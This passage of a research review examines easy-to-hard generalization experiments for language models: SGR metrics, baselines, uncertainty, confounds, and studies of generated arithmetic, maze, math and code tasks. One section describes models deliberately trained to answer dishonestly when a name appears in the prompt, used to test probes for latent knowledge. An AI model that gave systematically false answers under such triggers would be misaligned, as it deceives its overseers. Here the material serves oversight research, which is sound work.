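Sun and colleagues found a different problem with the ceiling. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llemma on problems from all five levels of MATH, from levels 1 to 3 only, and from levels 4 and 5 only. These are the scores on the hard test problems:

| Training problems | PRM800K solutions | MetaMath solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 9.9% | 13.7% |
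| Easy only | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Hard only | 13.0% | 15.3% |

The model trained on everything did worst on the hard problems, although it did best on the whole test. If we assume a floor of 5%, the same easy-trained model has an SGR with PRM800K solutions of 147% with the model trained on everything as the ceiling, and 90% with the hard-only model as the ceiling.

The hard-only model solved only two more of the 262 hard test problems than the easy-trained model with PRM800K solutions, and one more with MetaMath solutions. These differences are too small to show which kind of training is better. The hard-only model probably also had more training problems, since MATH has roughly six hard problems for every five easy ones.

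Chance is a less convincing explanation for the reinforcement learning results, because they all point the same way. Sun and colleagues' results allow a comparison between reinforcement learning on only easy problems and on problems of all levels, with answers available for every problem. This comparison is possible for three algorithms with PRM800K solutions and two with MetaMath solutions. In all five cases, the policies trained on only easy problems did better on the hard test. These cases aren't independent, since they share test problems and starting policies, but their consistency suggests that the training methods made poor use of the hard problems.

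Sun and colleagues reject SGR for this reason. They are right that it doesn't work with such a ceiling, but researchers could look for a better one. They could train the hard arm with several methods, choose the best on separate validation problems and use its test score as the ceiling. They would have to tune the easy arm just as carefully to keep the comparison fair.

### Why SGR is so uncertain

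Hase and colleagues report an SGR of 97% ± 59 percentage points for MMLU, so the data are compatible with anything from 38% to 156%. The intervals for GSM8K and StrategyQA are also very wide.

When the two arms score about the same, the uncertainty in SGR is approximately

(uncertainty in ceiling − easy arm) / (ceiling − floor).

Ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's score on the full MMLU test by 8.5 points. If they helped about as much on the college questions, an interval of ±59 points means the difference between the two arms was uncertain by about five percentage points, and either arm could have been several points better. With QLoRA, the gain over zero-shot was only 4.5 points, so the same uncertainty would make the interval wider than ±100 points.

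Hase and colleagues calculated their intervals with a block bootstrap. They put the model's answers in a grid with a row for each test question and a column for each of five random selections of training examples. They then drew rows and columns at random with replacement and recalculated the SGR 100,000 times. This accounts for luck in the choice of both test questions and training examples, which is better than treating the training examples as fixed. But five selections are few, and resampling them can't show how the model would have done with others.

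They describe the results for all their measures as statistically significant, but the p-value for both MMLU and StrategyQA is 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The MMLU result is also puzzling because its interval, 38% to 156%, excludes zero, which normally corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The mismatch may arise because a ratio can have a very skewed distribution, which a symmetrical interval describes badly. It could also be a copying error, since the two p-values are identical to four decimal places.

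These p-values test whether the SGR differs from zero, so a small one shows only that easy examples were better than none, which few people would dispute. Showing that easy labels are nearly as good as hard ones requires an interval for the SGR with a high lower end, as in the results for ARC split by grade.

Fieller's method, a standard way of calculating intervals for ratios, handles an uneven distribution better. It keeps every value R for which

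(easy arm − floor) − R × (ceiling − floor)

is not significantly different from zero. Suppose that easy supervision gains six points and hard supervision eight, each with a standard error of two points and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The SGR is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 32% to 134%. If the standard errors were above about 4.1 points, the interval would have no limits at all, because the data couldn't rule out that hard supervision had no effect.

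Reporting the difference between the arms in percentage points is simpler and usually more informative. An experimenter could decide in advance that a loss of up to two points is acceptable, then check whether the whole interval for the loss is below two. The difference doesn't depend on the floor, and it still works when the easy arm beats the ceiling. It doesn't show how much supervision helped in total, so readers still need all three scores.

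### When fine-tuning does harm

Kordi and colleagues' baseline can have the opposite bias, making transfer look too weak. They subtract the zero-shot scores of instruction-tuned models, which have already had a lot of supervised training, probably including on hard problems. Further training on a few hundred examples may improve these models only slightly, and it can undo some of the gains from the developers' training.

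Kordi and colleagues also trained their models much more intensively than Hase and colleagues, who generally made 12 updates to a small set of added weights. Kordi and colleagues updated every weight and went through each bin five times in batches of eight, which comes to about 750 updates for an MMLU-Pro bin and 47 for a MuSR bin. They found that fine-tuning on the official MATH answers or solutions lowered every model's score.

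A lower score on hard items after training on easy ones can therefore mean two different things. Suppose a model scores 60% on the hardest bin before fine-tuning:

| | After training on the easiest bin | After training on other items from the hardest bin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 55% | 54% | Fine-tuning does harm at any difficulty |
| Case 2 | 55% | 66% | Learning from easy items doesn't transfer |

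Kordi and colleagues' charts would show a loss of five points in both cases. The charts leave out results for models tested on the bin they trained on, because the training and test items would be identical. Splitting each bin into a training half and a test half would have provided this comparison. The split would work well for MMLU-Pro, with about 600 items per half, but not for MuSR, with fewer than 40 per half.

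In the first case, SGR would be (55 − 60) / (54 − 60), or 83%, which looks like good transfer even though both kinds of training made the model worse.

This objection doesn't refute their main finding that, on a given test bin, models trained on neighbouring bins generally did better than models trained on distant ones. If fine-tuning did the same amount of harm whatever the training bin, it would lower all these scores equally and couldn't produce that pattern. The pattern is therefore better evidence of fading transfer than the negative scores are. Training on a neighbouring bin can also serve as a rough ceiling. If training on bin 8 raises the score on bin 9 by six points and training on bin 0 raises it by two, easy training provides about a third of the benefit.

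The results could also be due to chance, particularly on the smaller benchmarks. Kordi and colleagues used one random seed, and a score of 50% on 75 items has a 95% interval of about ±11 points, compared with about ±3 points on an MMLU-Pro bin. The MMLU-Pro results therefore deserve much more weight than the MuSR results, and training base models with several seeds would test both better.

### Baselines for reward models

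A reward model trained on easy problems needs at least three comparisons. Majority voting shows what the policy can achieve without a reward model. An untrained scorer, such as the same language model asked whether each solution is correct, shows how much it could already judge. A reward model trained on problems of all levels shows how much better the judging could be. Suppose that these were the scores on hard problems when each method chooses among the same solutions:

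| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 45% |
| Voting weighted by an untrained scorer | 48% |
| Voting weighted by an easy-trained reward model | 50% |
| Voting weighted by a reward model trained on all levels | 52% |

The easy-trained reward model recovers 71% of the gap above majority voting, but only 50% of the gap above the untrained scorer.

In their reranking experiments, Sun and colleagues use majority voting as the only baseline. They don't test an untrained scorer, so it is unclear how much of the reward models' skill came from the easy labels.

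The missing baseline, which uses no human labels, could score high. Judging GSM8K solutions is the same kind of task as judging MATH solutions, and a model trained with ICM, without human labels, did it almost as well as one trained on correct labels. MATH is harder, and a Llemma model might not be able to judge its solutions without help. An experimenter can test this by training a reward model on ICM's labels and using it in the same weighted vote.

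One of Sun and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments comes closer to testing the ceiling. They ran iterative DPO on problems of all levels with MetaMath solutions, using an easy-trained reward model throughout. The policy also got rewards from the answer key, for easy problems only in one version and for all problems in the other. Adding the hard answers raised the score on hard test problems from 10.7% to 12.2%, or four more problems, and left the overall score at 29.2%. This suggests that the hard answers added little to what the reward model provided. However, both policies did worse on hard problems than the one they started from, which scored 14.9%, so the result may reflect the weakness of the training method more than the value of the hard answers.

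The choice of floor also affects Sun and colleagues' results for code. With 16 attempts, the reward model raised the 34-billion-parameter policy's score on interview problems from 6.0% to 10.7%, but the 6.0% comes from always choosing the most probable next token. When the policy sampled one program at random, it scored 3.3% in one set of results and 5.3% in another. The reward model's gain is therefore 4.7, 5.4 or 7.4 points, depending on which single-attempt score is used as the floor.

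The average accuracy of the 16 sampled programs would be a better floor, because it is the accuracy expected from choosing one of them at random. For the ceiling in mathematics, researchers could train the missing reward model without new annotation, because PRM800K already has human step labels for problems of all five levels.

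## What transfers on tasks built to exclude these confounds

Experimenters can avoid several of these confounds by writing a program that generates new problems with correct answers, including enough hard ones for both training and testing. Wu and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems to check for memorization. Experimenters can also control the difficulty, usually by making the problems bigger. But bigger problems tend to have longer questions or answers, so it is hard to separate the effects of difficulty and length, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

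### Small networks trained from scratch

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested whether neural networks could learn a procedure from small problems and apply it to larger ones. In their simplest task, the input is a string of 0s and 1s. At each position, the network has to output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so the answer to 1, 0, 0, 1 is 1, 1, 1, 0. They trained networks on strings of 32 digits and tested them on longer ones.

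They compared feed-forward and recurrent networks. A feed-forward network passes the input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run for more steps on a harder problem. With 44 layers of computation each, the recurrent networks solved 31% of the 40-digit strings and the feed-forward networks solved 25%. With extra steps, recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the harder strings. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-digit strings.

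The results for mazes were similar. Recurrent networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and more than 70% when they ran for five more steps than in training. Networks trained on 13 × 13 mazes solved over 97%, and an untrained network would solve almost none. The same training therefore gives an SGR of about 50% without the extra steps and over 70% with them.

Contamination can't explain these results, because the networks had no pretraining. Answer length might explain some of the failures, because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. But extra steps raised the scores without changing answer length, so the amount of computation also mattered.

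Chess puzzles keep the problem size fixed, since the board always has 64 squares and the answer is always one move. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on higher-rated ones. Extra steps helped here too, but only modestly. The puzzles came from games on the website Lichess and not from a generator, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles' Elo-style ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation each one needs.

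Experimenters can also make generated problems harder without making them bigger. *DART* (2026), a later study of recurrent networks, points out that one way is to give less information in the problem statement. For example, a sudoku with fewer numbers filled in is generally harder, but the completed grid is the same size.

### Models that label their own harder problems

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, extended this work to transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Their method relies on the fact that a model trained on problems up to a certain size can often solve slightly larger ones:

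1. Train a model on correctly labelled problems up to a certain size.
2. Generate slightly larger problems and have the model answer them.
3. If necessary, discard answers that are probably wrong.
4. Train the model on the original problems and its own answers, taking half of the examples from the newest set.
5. Repeat with larger problems.

Most of the models had only 14 million parameters and no pretraining. One started with sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first so that the model could add from right to left as people do. Each round introduced 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, and the model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Another model went from copying 10-digit strings to copying strings of more than 120 digits. Neither task required filtering.

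Harder tasks did require filtering, because the model trains on its own answers, including the wrong ones. If each round's model is only 97% as accurate as the labels it learned from, accuracy falls to 54% after 20 rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They used two filters, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. One discards answers that are much shorter than the longest in the same batch, since the models' wrong answers were often too short. The other keeps an answer only if most or all of several separately trained models agree on it.

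Without filtering, performance on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds. With the length filter, a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. For multiplication, training began with numbers of up to five digits. After seven rounds without filtering, the model got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems right. With both filters, its results were nearly perfect, and it went on to multiply nine-digit numbers.

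This is strong evidence that correct labels on small problems can be enough for much larger ones, and leakage can't explain the result. But the length filter works only because larger problems have longer answers, so the link between difficulty and length is part of the method as well as a confound in the test. A developer couldn't use this filter on tasks where a good answer to a hard question may be short.

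Two maze experiments partly separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of longer questions. In one, the number of points in the maze stayed at 30 while the shortest path grew from 9 moves to 30, so only the answer got longer. In the other, the path stayed at 9 moves while the maze grew, so only the question got longer. Without filtering the answers, performance collapsed in the first experiment and declined gradually in the second. Keeping only the answers on which three models agreed prevented both the collapse and the decline, and worked about as well as using a program to check each path.

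The method also needs a reliable way to make each round slightly harder than the last. In a faster version, Lee and colleagues added every problem size on which the model scored above 99%, which cut the number of rounds needed to reach ten-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. But they acknowledge that this schedule used correct answers to the harder problems, so it included a little supervision on them.

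### Telling knowledge from imitation

In most experiments with probes, the correct answer is also the answer the model tends to give. A successful probe might therefore be detecting the model's knowledge of the truth, or only predicting the model's output. A probe that only predicts the output would be useless for oversight when the output is false.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated the two by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets. On the addition dataset, the mistake was to make the first digit of the sum one too high, so a model prompted with Bob's name learned to accept 31 + 42 = 83 and reject 31 + 42 = 73.

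Linear probes were trained on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested on the hardest quarter with Bob's name in the prompt. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would match Bob's answers, while one that had learned to detect the model's knowledge would still match Alice's.

They measured how much of the performance gap between two probes each method recovered. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the average AUROC was 0.53 for the floor, 0.87 for the ceiling and 0.79 for the best method, which recovered 75% of the gap. When the training and test questions were equally difficult and only the name changed, the best method recovered 89%. These figures aren't SGRs, because the floor is a probe that follows false answers.

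Only the five arithmetic datasets contained generated problems. The best method recovered these shares of the gap:

| Task | Only the name changes | The questions are also harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | 94% | 49% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 88% |
| Modular addition | 71% | 73% |
| Squaring | 80% | 75% |

Harder questions made a large difference only in subtraction. Every answer was "True" or "False", so hard questions didn't need longer answers, although they did contain larger numbers. Two of the other datasets gave meaningless figures, such as −276%, because the floor and the ceiling were almost equal.

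This is better evidence for elicitation than a high score on a public benchmark, because copying the model's output would have failed. However, Mallen and colleagues apparently fine-tuned the models on correct answers to questions of all difficulties, so only the probes were limited to easy labels. The result shows that easy labels can help find knowledge in a model, but not that the model would have this knowledge without hard labels.

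The models' dishonesty was also artificial, since Mallen and colleagues added it through a small change to the weights and made it depend on a name in the prompt. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with the smaller change. They also point out that a model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives correct answers whenever people can check them. A probe trained on easy questions could then learn to track those answers instead of the truth, and this experiment wouldn't reveal it.

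### Larger problems of a familiar kind

More recent studies use reinforcement learning on generated problems. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a different group from Sun, Yu and colleagues, who trained the reward models on MATH, wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at different levels of complexity. They tested three kinds of transfer:

- **Larger problems:** a model that has learned to count rectangles in an eight-sided figure has to count them in a twelve-sided one.
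- **New combinations:** a model that has learned to find common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials has to find a common divisor of two polynomials.
- **New methods:** the test problems look like the training problems, but the familiar method fails or takes far too long.

One experiment measured transfer to larger problems by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on levels 1 and 2 and testing it mainly on level 3. On logic puzzles, the model's accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the training levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels and 8 points on harder problems.

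The model solved 3% of the hardest common-divisor problems (level 5) before training, and still solved 3% after training on levels 1 and 2 or on levels 1 to 4. Adding levels 3 and 4 didn't help either, so this result isn't evidence against easy supervision in particular.

In a follow-up, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using only basic problems. It then solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% of easy ones, 15–50% of medium ones and less than 10% of hard ones. Before training, it rarely solved problems above the basic level. This result, which doesn't rely on a public benchmark, supports Kordi and colleagues' claim that transfer fades as the gap in difficulty grows.

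Length could still explain much of the decline in mathematics. For example, Sun, Hu and colleagues define complexity as the number of digits in the answer for common-divisor problems and as the size of the matrix for matrix problems. But errors accumulating over longer solutions can't be the whole explanation. They found that in another model's wrong answers to matrix problems, the share of reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% at level 1 to below 40% at level 7. The model guessed more instead, even though its calculations became more accurate. The bouncing-ball programs are less vulnerable to this confound because a program that handles one collision correctly doesn't have to be longer to handle a hundred, though small numerical errors could still build up over many collisions.

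Generating new problems also doesn't remove pretraining leakage. Sun, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics topics may appear in pretraining data, and bouncing balls were already a popular informal test of language models. To avoid leakage, they based puzzles on a 2010 computer game and invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed every problem in 128 attempts. It eventually solved them all after training that first rewarded partly correct programs and then only fully correct ones.

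They also compared two ways of preparing the model for this family: training on puzzles about recognizing patterns, as the target puzzles were, or on puzzles about comparing numbers. The two sets were about equally difficult, but only the pattern puzzles led to success when the model then trained on the target family. In studies that sort a mixed benchmark by difficulty, transfer between distant bins may therefore fade because the bins contain different kinds of problems.

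### New combinations of familiar skills

In mathematics, training on separate skills rarely helped the model combine them. Sun, Hu and colleagues raised its accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on most tasks that combined skills rose by about 6 points or less. In the bouncing-ball study, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, compared with almost none before training. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of code, while the mathematics problems require a new line of reasoning.

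A combined problem is usually longer than its parts, so a model could still fail because of length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) addresses this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The expressions ((a + b) × c) − d and a − (b × (c + d)) have the same length and the same number of nested steps, but the second is "right-heavy" because its later terms contain the nested part. After reinforcement learning, models could handle problems with more numbers and with structures they had not seen in training. They still struggled with right-heavy structures even when the number of nested steps was the same, so length alone can't explain the difficulty.

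Other studies disagree about whether models need to see examples that combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples and then practised problems with three to five parts. Practice helped considerably if the worked examples included two-part problems, but not at all if they covered only the separate skills. The paper notes that this result is in tension with an experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) recommends teaching the separate skills first and then using reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on separate skills may not be enough, and that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

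Training on pairs of combined problems may help models solve longer chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. But some of the gain may come from learning the format of a chained problem, and joining existing problems doesn't rule out contamination.

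Several of these methods reward correct answers to combined problems, so they won't help with oversight when people can check each part of a task but not the whole.

### New methods

Neither the mathematics tests nor the code tests gave good evidence that models learn to find new methods. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on problems that required a new method stayed near zero in most of Sun, Hu and colleagues' tests and in the bouncing-ball study. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one mathematics test, but only because the familiar method still worked on some simple variants. On matrix problems, accuracy was 70% before training and fell by 30 points afterwards, so practising the familiar method may have made the model less likely to try another.

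Confounds that make transfer look too strong can't explain these failures. But neither study reports training a model on problems that require the new methods, so it is unclear whether the models failed because they were trained on easy problems or because they couldn't have learned these methods from any problems.

### Control and realism

These tasks are unlike the work people need help overseeing. A program can check every answer in them, but no program can generate research proposals of known difficulty along with a correct verdict on each. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that defining difficulty is an open problem in mathematics and natural language. Their agreement filter would also be hard to apply to open-ended work, because two good research proposals won't match word for word. Mallen and colleagues note that their models generally can't produce output that people find hard to evaluate.

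A controlled task can isolate a mechanism. If a model trained on 16-digit sums learns to add 100-digit numbers, we can rule out that the test was on the web or that the answer key was wrong. Failures are informative too. If a model can't combine two skills in a problem with a definite answer, developers shouldn't assume it will combine them in work where they couldn't detect the failure.

This justifies the experiments as tests of what can happen, but they don't show how much transfer to expect elsewhere. Transfer to new combinations was weak in mathematics and strong in code, although both have answers a program can check. The mechanisms also differ. A small network with no pretraining has no knowledge to elicit, so Schwarzschild and colleagues' results concern learning a procedure. Hase and colleagues' theory is about eliciting knowledge, which only the experiment with Alice and Bob tests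 directly.

Researchers can give up some control for more realism, as Canavan and colleagues did when they added distracting features to existing questions. Mallen and colleagues also tested less artificial datasets, and the results varied widely. When the test questions were harder, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on product-review sentiment but only 40% on science questions.

Researchers could also learn more from generated tasks than they have so far. Hard training problems take almost no effort to generate, so a study could include a comparison model trained on hard problems for every kind of transfer and report SGR. It could also vary difficulty while keeping question and answer length the same.
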